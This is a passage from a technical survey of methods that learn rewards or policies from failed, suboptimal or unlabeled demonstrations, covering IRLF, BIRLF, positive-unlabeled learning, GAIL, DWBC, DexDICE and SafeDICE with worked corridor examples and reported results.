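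This also explains why lowering λ gradually can work. A policy that falls half the time has a variance of 0.25, and one that falls a tenth of the time has a variance of 0.09. A λ of 0.15 would be too small at first but safe later.

Failures can't affect the final policy if they start from the same states and use the same features as the successes. The matching condition then already fixes μ(π), so the squared distance is the same for every permitted policy. In the two-route example, the failure and success weights end at −1.8 and −0.4 with λ = 0.5, and at −3.6 and +1.4 with λ = 0.25. Both pairs add up to the same −2.2 as before, and the policy falls once in ten runs, just as it would have without the failures.

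Failures can still matter if they start elsewhere, if the designer describes them with additional features (which IRLF allows), or if learning stops before the match is exact. When α is small, the feedback through w_F also makes the weights approach the solution faster by a factor of about 1 / (1 − variance/λ), which is 2 for a variance of 0.09 and λ = 0.18. This factor doesn't depend on μ_F, so near the solution, replacing the failures' features with arbitrary numbers would speed up learning just as much.

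### A moving obstacle, a factory and a telepresence robot

Shiarlis and colleagues tested IRLF in a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a target near a moving obstacle. They wrote one reward for good behavior and another for bad behavior, and generated demonstrations from each. They then scored the learned policies under both rewards over 20 runs of 60 rounds, in three versions of the task:

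- In the *contrasting* version, the good runs reached the target and avoided the obstacle, while the bad runs sought out the obstacle. IRLF learned faster than the success-only method and scored higher on the good reward, with similar scores on the bad one.
- In the *overlapping* version, the bad runs went for both the obstacle and the target. IRLF again scored higher on the good reward, so it didn't learn to avoid the target.
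- In the *complementary* version, the good runs aimed for the target without regard to the obstacle, and the bad runs aimed only for the obstacle. IRLF did better on both rewards and scored lower on the bad one than even the good demonstrations did.

Lowering λ gradually made learning more stable in all three versions, but slower in the contrasting and complementary ones.

The paper describes drawing one set of starting states for each training run, which suggests that the successes and failures shared them. If they did, the exact solution would have been the same with or without the failures, and some of IRLF's advantage reflects how close each method got to that solution in 60 rounds. The complementary result also supports this, because a learner that had matched the good runs exactly would have avoided the obstacle no better than they did, at least from the training states. Running the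 success-only method for longer would show how much of the advantage remains.

IRLF's advantage might also come from having more data, since it received failures in addition to the same successes. In the contrasting version, the researchers raised the number of starting states for successes from 5 to 50, 200 and 2,000 while keeping 5 for failures, and IRLF stayed ahead throughout. Five extra starting states add almost nothing to 2,000, so more data alone can't explain the advantage, though faster convergence still could.

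Adding the failures made the learned reward low at the obstacle and in the cells around it, as in the true reward. Without them, the reward was flat there, probably because the good runs and the learner's own policy both seldom went near the obstacle and so differed too little there to change the weights much. The failures immediately provided a large difference. The low reward would matter if the robot later started next to the obstacle.

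The factory task had 512 states and five features, and involved shaping, cleaning, painting and joining two parts. The good reward gave 0.4 for joining the parts and smaller amounts for cleaning and painting them. The bad reward gave 1 for a clean part A and 0.4 for painting it, but −2 for joining. The failed demonstrations were therefore partly right, because the good reward also gave some credit for a clean and painted part A. IRLF scored very close to the original policy on the good reward and lower than the success-only method on the bad one.

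In the last experiment, an expert steered a telepresence robot along 47 trajectories toward a person it was meant to interact with, while avoiding someone else standing or moving nearby. For safety, the researchers staged 59 failures in a simulator, where the robot ran into people, followed them or stood next to them. The true reward was unknown, so the researchers used the success-only method to estimate a reward from each set of trajectories and treated the two estimates as the truth. They then generated new demonstrations from these rewards and tested whether the algorithms could recover good behavior.

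IRLF scored substantially higher on the good reward, but all methods scored about the same on the bad one. Shiarlis and colleagues conclude that imitating the good behavior was enough to avoid the bad behavior in this setting. The "ground truth" was also a weighted sum of the same 1,401 features that the algorithms used, so the test couldn't show whether those features captured what people dislike about a robot's behavior. The researchers did not run the learned policy on a robot, leaving that for later work.

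*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* notes that IRLF needs labels for successes and failures, and a reward that is linear in known features. Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) relaxed the second requirement in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used a neural network to learn features from images and applied IRLF's formula to the output of its second-to-last layer. The failures are the learner's own unsuccessful attempts at parts of a task. A person then demonstrates only the parts that went wrong. In most of the grid and car-parking tests, the method needed fewer demonstration steps than the methods it was compared with. But none of the comparisons isolated the effect of the failures, so the reduction may come entirely from the better-targeted demonstrations.

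Unlike visitation distributions, which record each state and action, feature totals also don't record where in a run something happened. To locate the problem, *TW-CRL* (2025) assumes that the last state of every failed run is a trap and that the run gradually approached it. This is right for a robot that ends up in the pit. But if a robot runs out of time one cell short of the goal, *TW-CRL* marks that cell as a trap.

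### Half-spaces and virtual grasps

IRLF produces a single set of weights. In 2019, Xie and colleagues developed a Bayesian version, BIRLF, which estimates how probable different rewards are. Their demonstrators were all trying to succeed, and the researchers had noticed that failed grasps usually look like successful ones until the last few steps, when the fingers close slightly off target.

If a demonstrator took the best action *a* in state *s*, then for every alternative *a′*

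$$\omega\cdot\big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,a')\big) \ge 0,$$

where ω contains the reward weights and μ(*s*,*a*) the expected feature totals after taking *a*. Each inequality keeps the half of the weight space on one side of a flat boundary. Together, the inequalities from the successes enclose the weights under which every demonstrated action was optimal. The failures define a similar region, containing the weights under which the failed actions would have been optimal.

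In the corridor, stepping sideways at cell 4 takes two more steps than going forward but avoids a fall. A successful run therefore gives the inequality 2ω_steps − ω_falls ≥ 0. If the reward is −1 per step, this means the penalty for the pit is at least 2. The failed run gives the reverse inequality.

BIRLF compares the directions in which the boundaries face, rather than simply excluding the failures' region. A pair of boundaries scores 1 if they face the same way and 0 if they face opposite ways. Each reward's score, ΔU, is how well its policy's boundaries match those of the successes minus how well they match those of the failures. At cell 4, a reward that sends the robot to the ledge scores 1 − 0 = 1, and one that sends it into the pit scores 0 − 1 = −1. The boundaries for the shared steps in cells 0 to 3 match both the successes and the failures, so they do little to separate the two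 rewards.

The probability of a reward is then proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\alpha\sum Q + \beta\,\Delta U\Big)\,P(r),$$

where α and β are constants and the sum runs over the values of all the demonstrated actions. This sum includes the failed runs, so BIRLF treats a failure partly as something to imitate and partly as something to avoid, which suits runs that go wrong only at the end. The program repeatedly proposes slightly different weights and usually moves to them if they are more probable, while a neural network learns the features.

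Early in training, ΔU fluctuates around zero. A variant called BIRLF-A therefore adds the absolute value of ΔU to the exponent, multiplied by a second constant that starts at 1,000 and falls to 100, the value of β. At first, the two terms together add 110 to the exponent when ΔU is +0.1 and 90 when it is −0.1, so the learner gets nearly as much credit for resembling the failures as for resembling the successes. IRLF's squared distance has the same problem. By the end, a negative ΔU adds nothing, and the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

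Volunteers used virtual-reality controllers to make a simulated robot grasp boxes and mugs, and a physics engine labeled each attempt a success or a failure. They produced 87 successes and 33 failures with the boxes, and 76 successes and 44 failures with the mugs. The table gives the mean squared error in relative reward compared with successful human grasps. The total number of demonstrations stayed the same as the mix of successes and failures changed, but the success-only methods used only the successes.

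| Method | Box, 1:1 | Box, 2:1 | Box, 4:1 | Mug, 1:1 | Mug, 2:1 | Mug, 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRLF | 1.30% | 0.78% | 0.82% | 5.88% | 3.12% | 3.93% |
| An earlier method using both kinds | 2.17% | 1.15% | 1.18% | 5.98% | 5.19% | 5.26% |
| Maximum entropy, successes only | 4.33% | 3.99% | 4.13% | 6.10% | 5.77% | 6.04% |
| Bayesian, successes only | 8.00% | 7.15% | 7.20% | 9.67% | 8.42% | 9.09% |

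BIRLF did slightly worse with a 4:1 ratio of successes to failures than with a 2:1 ratio. This is probably noise rather than evidence that the failures were more useful than the successes that replaced them, because the success-only methods also did slightly worse, even though they had more demonstrations.

In another comparison, the success-only methods received as many demonstrations as BIRLF did in total, all of them successful, and BIRLF still came closest to the human grasps. A claim about failures needs this equal-sized comparison, but BIRLF also differs from the ordinary Bayesian method in how it uses successes, since half of ΔU measures agreement with them. Comparing BIRLF with a version that uses only that half would show what the failures contribute. The researchers also defined the "true" reward from the hand positions in successful demonstrations, so the scores measure resemblance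 to those grasps rather than how often the robot held on to the object.

### When the demonstrator is only somewhat worse

IRLF and BIRLF use failures to lower the estimated reward for bad behavior. A separate line of theory assumes that a demonstrator falls short of the best behavior by no more than a set limit, and rules out any reward under which the shortfall would be larger. The second driver's demonstration in the corridor capped the pit's penalty in this way. Setting the limit too low will make the learner underestimate the danger of the pit.

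Poiani and colleagues assume that one expert is optimal and that demonstrator *i* falls short by at most ξ_i from any starting state. Their theorem states that a reward fits all the demonstrators exactly when it fits the expert and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\zeta(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s'\Big] \le \xi_i$$

for every demonstrator *i* and starting state *s′*. As before, ζ measures how much worse an action is than the expert's choice, and it counts only for actions the expert never takes. The total damage from those actions can't exceed the declared shortfall. It follows that, for every action demonstrator *i* takes and the expert never does,

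$$\zeta(s,a) \le \min\Big\{\frac{\xi_i}{d_{s'}(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big\},$$

where d_{s′}(s) is the discounted number of visits to *s* from *s′*. The second term is the limit that applies anyway when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.9, that general limit is 10. Suppose a driver falls short by at most 0.5, always goes forward at cell 4, and visits that cell only once. If we start the count at cell 4, going forward there can be at most 0.5 worse than the ledge. We learn much less about an action the driver takes only occasionally. If the driver goes forward one time in ten, the limit rises to 5. At one time in a hundred, the formula gives 50, which is above the general limit and so adds nothing.

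The smaller set of rewards takes more data to estimate. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the problem is at least as hard as learning from the expert alone. When the demonstrators' declared shortfalls are small, they also show that the amount of data required grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the demonstrators' rarer actions. A simple algorithm that samples every state and action equally needs close to the theoretical minimum amount of data when the shortfalls are small compared with these probabilities. However, the algorithm must be able to observe what each demonstrator would do in any state it chooses, which would mean putting people in unsafe states to learn about them.

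Kim and colleagues removed the optimal expert in 2026. Their method sets a limit ε_k on the shortfall of each demonstrator *k*, with rewards scaled so that they are never negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. The set of compatible rewards can only shrink as demonstrators join. A new one is certain to shrink it if

$$\varepsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|Z|},$$

where *Z* is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α here is the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside it. To see why, consider a reward that pays equally for every pair in *Z* and nothing elsewhere. It makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, but the newcomer falls short by α/|*Z*|. If the newcomer's declared limit is smaller than that, this reward has to go. With 20 visited pairs and a newcomer who spends 10% of the time elsewhere, the limit must be below 0.005. The condition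 is sufficient but not necessary, so a worse demonstrator may still help.

Kim and colleagues measure what remains uncertain by the *gap*, the most by which the truly optimal policy could fall short under any reward still in the set. They give two ways to bound it. If some mixture of the demonstrators has visitation distribution *d* and average declared limit ε, then

$$\text{gap} \le \lVert d - d^*\rVert_1 + \varepsilon ,$$

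where *d*\* belongs to the optimal policy. If the distributions differ by 0.1 in total and ε is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.12. This bound is useful only when the demonstrators together behave almost optimally.

The other bound works even if all the demonstrators are poor, provided that they cover enough different mistakes. For every misleading reward, meaning one under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ, some demonstrator must meet two conditions. Its shortfall must be within δ of its declared limit under a reward that makes the optimal policy best, and switching to the misleading reward must improve the optimal policy's return by more than the demonstrator's. If δ is 0.02 and the limit is 0.10, the demonstrator starts at least 0.08 behind the optimal policy. Under the misleading reward, it is even further behind the optimal policy, which now falls short by more than 0.02.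 The demonstrator's shortfall therefore exceeds 0.10, which rules the reward out. If every misleading reward is ruled out this way, the gap is at most δ. The declared limits need to be precise, because vague ones wouldn't rule out enough rewards.

In the grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, Kim and colleagues also tested demonstrators of increasing skill, each of whom knew one more shortcut than the last. The shortfall of the optimal policy under the recovered reward fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with all twenty. With the maximum-entropy method, it fell from 0.594 to 0.330. This test is easier than the earlier one, in which each demonstrator knew a single shortcut, because the twentieth demonstrator was optimal. A version for language models learned from demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools to rank correct sequences of calculator calls above ones with a mistake.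 It ranked them correctly in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

A small gap doesn't mean that the learner has found a useful reward. Upper limits on shortfalls never exclude the constant reward, however many demonstrators there are. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set that maximizes

$$r\cdot(\bar d - d_{\text{base}}),$$

where the first distribution is the demonstrators' average and the second comes from a baseline policy that is clearly worse. The baseline does the job of a negative demonstration here. Unlike IRLF's squared distance, this expression has a fixed direction, from the bad behavior toward the better behavior, so the learner gets no credit for being far away on the wrong side. For a small environment, it is also a linear program, which has no false peaks.

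The method still depends on knowing the limits ε_k. When they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while checking the results on validation data. Limits that are too tight will exclude the true reward.

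## Unlabeled behavior is not unsafe behavior

Most of the methods so far need someone to label the bad runs. Robots also produce many recordings that nobody has labeled, and a learner that treats them all as bad will also avoid any acceptable behavior they contain.

*Positive-unlabeled learning* trains a classifier from labeled examples of one class, here safe behavior, and an unlabeled pool that mixes both classes. In *negative-unlabeled learning*, the labeled examples are unsafe instead. The pool provides some of the information about unsafe behavior that safe examples lack, but only if the learner accounts for the safe behavior also in the pool.

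### A score that stops at 0.77

Let d_S be the visitation distribution of safe behavior, d_N that of unsafe behavior and d_U that of the pool. If a share η of the pool is safe, then

$$d_U = \eta\, d_S + (1-\eta)\, d_N .$$

The share η is the *class prior*. Suppose it is 0.3, and we train a discriminator to output 1 for the safe demonstrations and 0 for the pool, with equal weight on the two datasets. With unlimited data, its best output for a state-action pair is

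$$c = \frac{d_S}{d_S + d_U}.$$

A pair that occurs only in unsafe behavior scores 0. For a pair that occurs only in safe behavior, d_U is 0.3 d_S, so the score is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. No pair can score higher, because the pool also contains safe behavior and training lowers the score for those copies. A pair that scores 0.77 has a 100% chance of being safe, so the score is not the probability that a pair is safe.

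The scores still rank pairs correctly, because a pair's score rises whenever it becomes more common in safe behavior relative to unsafe behavior. But a cutoff of 0.8 would reject every pair. To accept exactly the pairs in the pool that are more likely safe than unsafe, the learner needs a cutoff of 1/(1 + 2η), which is 0.625 here but would be 0.38 if 80% of the pool were safe.

With limited data, even the order can be wrong. Suppose the discriminator is a network large enough to memorize ten labeled runs. In a continuous environment, no two recordings contain exactly the same numbers, so the network can drive its training loss toward zero by outputting 1 for every labeled step and 0 for everything else, including the safe 30% of the pool. The ideal discriminator's loss is 0.70 even if safe and unsafe behavior never overlap, because it must output a value between 0 and 1 for every safe step.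 Further training therefore moves the network away from the ideal and toward rejecting good behavior that nobody labeled.

### Subtracting the safe part of the pool

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) traces the standard correction to Elkan and Noto (2008), who treated each unlabeled example as partly positive and partly negative. In 2014 and 2015, du Plessis and colleagues turned this idea into unbiased estimates of a classifier's error.

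Write ℓ₊ for the loss on an example when the right answer is "safe", and ℓ₋ for the loss when the right answer is "unsafe". The classifier's *risk* is its average loss over the mixture:

$$R = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_+] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_N[\ell_-].$$

The learner has no unsafe examples from which to compute the last term. But the formula for the pool gives (1 − η)d_N = d_U − ηd_S, so

$$R = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_+] + \mathbb{E}_U[\ell_-] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_-].$$

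For example, suppose a pool of 100 steps contains 30 safe ones, and a classifier accepts 90% of the safe steps and 20% of the unsafe ones. It accepts 27 + 14 = 41 steps, so counting the whole pool as unsafe gives an apparent error of 0.41. The classifier also accepts 90% of the labeled safe steps, so we subtract 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. This leaves 0.14, the error from the 14 unsafe steps it accepted. Adding 0.03 for the 3 safe steps it rejected gives the true error of 0.17.

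The calculation needs the right class prior. If we wrongly assumed that half the pool was safe, we would subtract 0.45, and the unsafe steps would appear to contribute −0.04. If we assumed that 10% was safe, they would appear to contribute 0.32, and training would make the classifier too strict.

Data from the pool can't fully determine which prior is right. A pool that looks 30% safe could equally be 20% safe, if an eighth of the unsafe behavior looks exactly like the safe demonstrations. The data give only an upper limit on the safe share, unless the learner assumes that some safe behavior never appears in unsafe runs.

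A flexible network creates a second problem even when the prior is correct. If the network memorizes the labeled steps and rejects everything else, it makes no apparent errors on the pool, but the correction still subtracts 0.3. The estimated error is then −0.3, while the true error is 0.3 because the network rejects all 30 safe steps in the pool. If the loss is unbounded, the estimate can keep falling indefinitely.

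Kiryo and colleagues therefore replaced the part that stands in for the unsafe examples with

$$\max\big\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_U[\ell_-] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_-]\big\}.$$

In the example, this raises the memorizing network's score only to zero, which ties with a perfect classifier. So when the difference falls too far below zero on a batch of data, the training procedure takes a step to raise it again. One experiment tested this by separating even from odd handwritten digits with 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. With the uncorrected subtraction, the network's test error was low at first and then rose. The non-negative version ended with the lowest error, below that of an ordinary classifier trained on the same 100 even digits and 50 labeled odd ones.

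### Successes marked as failures

In *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), the learner practices in the environment while a discriminator learns to tell its runs from the expert's, and the discriminator's score serves as the learner's reward. Early on, the learner nearly always fails, so marking its runs as negative does little harm. Once the learner starts to succeed, the discriminator has to tell the learner's successes from the expert's, which it can do only from irrelevant details such as the lighting.

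In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) proposed treating the learner's runs as unlabeled. Their method and GAIL both came close to the expert on a simulated walking robot, but they differed on two harder tasks, in which a robot arm lifted an object or stacked one cube on another. In the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the expert runs it had trained on but rejected more and more of the expert runs held back for testing. With the non-negative loss, the discriminator accepted all the held-back expert runs and still rejected failures, and the robot learned faster and did almost as well as the expert. The method also beat GAIL by a wide margin at stacking, though it stayed below the best possible performance.

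The class prior should rise during training, because the learner succeeds more often as it improves. Xu and Denil kept it fixed and found by trial that 0.5 worked best for lifting. The discriminator classified everything as a failure at much lower values and as a success at much higher ones. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the earlier version of the loss, without the lower limit of zero, to a fixed dataset and also fixes the prior at 0.5.

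In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured how much harm the mislabeled successes do by using the true reward to remove them from the negative examples, changing nothing else. Their learner followed written instructions in a small grid world. The table gives success rates when the learner had one sixty-fourth of the demonstrations that plain cloning needed to master each task.

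| Task | Cloning | GAIL | GAIL, successes removed | Swapped instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 67.3% | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 65.2% | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.8% | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

The last column shows a remedy that doesn't need the true reward. The researchers kept the learner's run but replaced its instruction with another. A run that puts a green ball next to a red key succeeds under its original instruction but almost certainly fails at "put the blue ball next to the blue key". They also used expert runs cut off before the end as negative examples. Pacaud and colleagues later used a similar swap to train Guardian. The swap works only when the learner has several possible goals, although Żołna and colleagues showed that one can embed a single task in a larger family of tasks.

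### Weighting the steps in a mixed pool

GAIL requires a learner that can act in the environment during training. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) applied the positive-unlabeled loss to offline learning. Its method, *discriminator-weighted behavioral cloning* (DWBC), copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to steps that look like the expert's. With unlimited data, the best output under the corrected loss is η d_S/d_U, where d_S now represents the expert's behavior. This is the probability that a step in the pool comes from the expert, so it reaches 1 where the uncorrected score stopped at 0.77.

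A step in the pool gets the weight 1/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the discriminator's output. The labeled expert steps have a separate, adjustable weight. The discriminator also receives the probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action. This helps when the labels cover only the ends of expert runs and the pool contains their beginnings, because a partly trained policy can give a high probability to an expert action in a state that the labels don't cover.

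DWBC limits *d* to between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights in the pool range from 1.1 to 10. This gives bad steps less weight but never removes them. Suppose that 90% of the recorded actions at cell 4 go forward into the pit and get the lowest weight, while the other 10% go sideways and get the highest. The two groups then have equal total weight, and a policy cloned from the pool alone would drive into the pit half the time. The labeled expert steps would lower this rate, but it may still be too high to meet a safety constraint.

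Xu and colleagues measured reward, not safety, in simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks where they hid expert runs among poor ones. In one hopping task, the learner had a single labeled expert run, and the unlabeled pool held nine more among 1,000 random ones. DWBC scored 86.7 out of 100, compared with 24.2 for cloning the labeled run alone. It had the highest score on 21 of 24 tasks of this kind, but on only about half of the 12 tasks whose pools contained runs of every skill level.

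Newer methods have outperformed DWBC. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) points out that a discriminator that also takes input from the policy isn't guaranteed to estimate how common a state-action pair is. Its method did well on two kinds of pool, while DWBC did well on only one. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) reports another method that outperformed DWBC in the paper's own tests. The underlying difficulties persist. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) proposes a new regularization term for discriminators of this type, and *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) proposes a new estimator for cases where one class is much rarer than the other.

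Researchers have also adapted DWBC to start from bad runs instead of good ones. *UNIQ* (2024) includes, for comparison, a version that trains the discriminator to recognize undesired behavior and weights each step in the pool by 1/*d* − 1, where *d* is the discriminator's output. With an ideal discriminator, this weight equals the odds that the step is acceptable. A step with a 20% chance of being undesired gets a weight of 4, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.25. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) describes a version that has one discriminator for good behavior and another for bad, and uses the difference between their scores.

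### Runs that earn too much

A learner can also generate the unlabeled pool itself. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) assume that the reward is known and that the demonstrators are safe and earn nearly as much as the constraints allow. Any run the learner finds that earns more than the demonstrators do presumably breaks a constraint somewhere.

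In the corridor, with no penalty for the pit in the reward, the ledge runs earn 8 and the straight run earns 10. The straight run must therefore enter a forbidden cell. All its cells except cell 5 also appear in the ledge runs, so cell 5 must be the forbidden one, and we can infer this without a labeled fall. Usually more than one candidate remains, so Peng and Billard treat the states in such runs as unlabeled.

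Peng and Billard mark a state as reliably unsafe if it is far from every demonstrated state. They train a classifier on these states and the demonstrated ones, let the learner search for high-reward runs that respect the new constraint, and repeat. They don't use the corrected risk because it assumes that the labeled examples are a random sample of everything safe. A driver who always takes the ledge breaks this assumption. If the pool contains another safe route, the labeled examples never include it, and the correction counts it as unsafe.

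When a simulated robot arm had to infer hidden speed limits from 30 demonstrations, the resulting policy broke the limits in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for a maximum-entropy method. With hidden obstacles in three dimensions, it entered the forbidden region in fewer than 1% of steps. However, only 48% of the region the classifier marked as forbidden was actually forbidden, so the low violation rate came with a good deal of unnecessary avoidance.

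Peng and Billard acknowledge that the result depends strongly on the distance threshold. With a threshold of zero, almost every undemonstrated state would count as unsafe. For a running robot with 18 state variables, they set the threshold by assuming that about 80% of the states in the unlabeled runs were unsafe, which amounts to guessing the class prior. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), an earlier approach to the same problem, moves the cutoff of a labeled-versus-unlabeled classifier, which also requires a guess.

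### Slow and safe, fast and possibly unsafe

Runs that are both fast and safe can be hard to collect, so *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses separate demonstrations for each quality. Its learner receives safe demonstrations that may be slow, high-performing demonstrations that may be unsafe, and a larger unlabeled pool. It receives no reward or cost signals and can't practice in the environment.

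Let d_P be the visitation distribution of the high-performing demonstrations. The aim is to find the visitation distribution *d*, among those that some policy can produce, that solves

$$\min_d\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{supp}(d)\subseteq \mathrm{supp}(d_S).$$

The first part measures how far the policy departs from the high-performing behavior. The policy is also limited to the *support* of the safe demonstrators' behavior, which is the set of state-action pairs that occur in it at least sometimes.

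Suppose a cautious driver waits for a long time at cell 2 and then takes the ledge. A fast driver never waits and goes straight through the pit nine times in ten. A method that pulls the policy toward the cautious driver's distribution copies some of the waiting. DexDICE uses the cautious driver only to decide what is allowed. Waiting is allowed, but the fast driver never does it, so the policy doesn't either. Going forward at cell 4 is not allowed, so the policy takes the ledge without waiting. If the fast driver had never taken the ledge, no policy could have satisfied both conditions, so DexDICE has to assume that the two drivers' behavior overlaps in this way.

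To decide whether a pair is allowed, a learner would ideally compare how common it is in unsafe and in safe behavior. DexDICE has no labeled unsafe behavior, but rearranging the formula for the pool gives

$$\frac{d_N}{d_S} = \frac{1}{1-\eta}\,\frac{d_U}{d_S} - \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

If a pair is twice as common in the pool as in the safe demonstrations and 30% of the pool is safe, the pair is 2.4 times as common in unsafe behavior as in safe behavior. If 60% of the pool is safe, it is 3.5 times as common. This ratio depends on η, the safe fraction of the pool, but the order of the pairs doesn't, because the ratio always rises with d_U/d_S.

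Seo and colleagues therefore skip the class prior, which they describe as notoriously hard to identify. They train a discriminator to estimate d_S/d_U and choose the cutoff so that it rejects at most a small share κ of the pairs in the safe demonstrations (1% in the main experiments). A second discriminator estimates d_P/d_U. The program then gives more weight to pairs in the pool that are allowed and typical of fast behavior, and clones the pool with those weights.

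Their theorem concerns an ideal policy that never leaves the estimated safe set. If κ is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, this policy has no chance of entering the unsafe region. Here "unsafe region" means everything in the pool outside the safe demonstrators' support. A perfect discriminator scores exactly 0 there, so if the actual discriminator is never off by more than 0.05 and the cutoff is 0.1, no unsafe pair can pass.

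The theorem requires the error to be small at every pair, including rare ones, and everything in the safe demonstrators' support to actually be safe. κ must also be larger when there are fewer safe demonstrations. Seo and colleagues use diagnostics to monitor these conditions but don't certify that they hold. The policy they deploy gives every action some probability, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Moving each proposed action to the nearest allowed one reduces this gap but can't close it in general.

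They tested DexDICE on 38 simulated tasks. For each task, the demonstrations were ten safe runs and ten high-performing runs from the task's dataset, and the pool was the whole dataset. A method counts as safe on a task if its average cost stays within a positive limit. The table compares DexDICE with DemoDICE-S, which pulls the policy toward the distribution of the safe demonstrations, and TraC, an offline safe reinforcement learning method that received estimated reward and cost labels. DWBC-S looks for high-performing steps within the safe demonstrations. Returns are on a scale from 0 to 1.

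| Method | Tasks within the limit | Tasks with the best safe return | Return, Safety Gymnasium | Return, Bullet Safety Gym | Return, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| DemoDICE-S | 32 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| TraC | 29 | 9 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| DWBC-S | 7 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Cloning the fast runs | 5 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

DemoDICE-S was safe on one more task than DexDICE, so the support constraint's advantage is that it preserves more performance. In separate tests on six tasks, DexDICE did poorly when it had only two safe demonstrations or when only 5% of the high-performing runs were also safe.

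For the real-world test, one operator used a joystick to drive a wheeled robot past two obstacles 114 times. Ten runs were deliberately aggressive, ten were deliberately conservative, and all 114 went into the pool. Over ten trials, DexDICE reached the goal every time, took 16.9 seconds on average, and never came within the unsafe distance of an obstacle. DemoDICE-U, which also pulls the policy toward the safe distribution but uses the pool, succeeded eight times and was too close 0.69% of the time.

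Cloning only the conservative runs also succeeded eight times, took 36.0 seconds, and was too close 3.81% of the time. This policy was trained only on safe behavior and still broke the distance rule, presumably because small errors took it into situations that the ten runs didn't cover. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, so the difference between ten and eight successes means little. The difference in violations is more informative, though it also comes from only ten trials per policy.

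### When a pool can replace unsafe labels

In principle, then, a learner can rank behavior by safety without a single labeled failure. The quality of the ranking depends on what is in the pool. Kiryo and colleagues recall a condition under which safe labels and a pool are likely to beat safe and unsafe labels, for models that aren't too flexible:

$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{n_S}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_U}} < \frac{1-\eta}{\sqrt{n_N}},$$

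where the *n*'s are the numbers of safe, unlabeled and unsafe examples. With 100 safe labels, an unlimited pool and a safe share of 0.3, the two sides are equal at about 540 unsafe labels. If 90% of the pool is safe, they are equal at between one and two. The condition compares upper bounds on error and assumes independent examples, so these numbers are rough. But they suggest that a pool replaces unsafe labels well when it is full of unsafe behavior, and badly when failures are rare.

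The cutoff is harder to replace. Suppose it accepts 99% of safe pairs and 40% of the pool. If 40% of the pool is safe, only about 1% of the accepted pairs are unsafe, but if 30% is safe, about 26% are unsafe. The acceptance rates are the same in both cases, so a learner that sets its cutoff as DexDICE does can't use them to tell which case it is in. SafeDICE, which starts from labeled unsafe runs, has to estimate the unsafe share of its pool for the same reason.

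A few labeled unsafe steps could test the cutoff more directly. If someone marks 50 independent unsafe steps and the cutoff rejects them all, we can say with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 6% of unsafe steps of that kind. Xu and Denil also derive a risk that combines safe, unsafe and unlabeled examples, and suggest it for cases where one can collect some definite failures. Both uses would need far fewer unsafe demonstrations than training a classifier on them from scratch.

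## Removing unsafe behavior from a mixed dataset

Bad recordings are sometimes the easiest to label. For example, cars store data from just before a crash, and users report a chatbot's offensive replies. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is designed for this situation. It learns offline from a few demonstrations labeled unsafe and a large unlabeled pool of safe and unsafe ones.

Let *a* be the unsafe share of the pool, which was 1 − η in the earlier notation. Then

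$$d_U = (1-a)\,d_S + a\,d_N .$$

A policy cloned from the pool copies both kinds of behavior. The labeled runs show what d_N looks like, and the learner has to use them to approximate d_S from d_U.

### Why the learner can't simply flee

The obvious approach is to find the policy whose visitation distribution *d* is as far as possible from the unsafe one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

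$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_N) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\log\frac{d(s,a)}{d_N(s,a)} .$$

This works well for a learner trained to get close to a distribution, because the divergence is never below zero. But it has no upper limit. If a policy takes an action that the unsafe policy never takes, d_N is zero there and the divergence is infinite.

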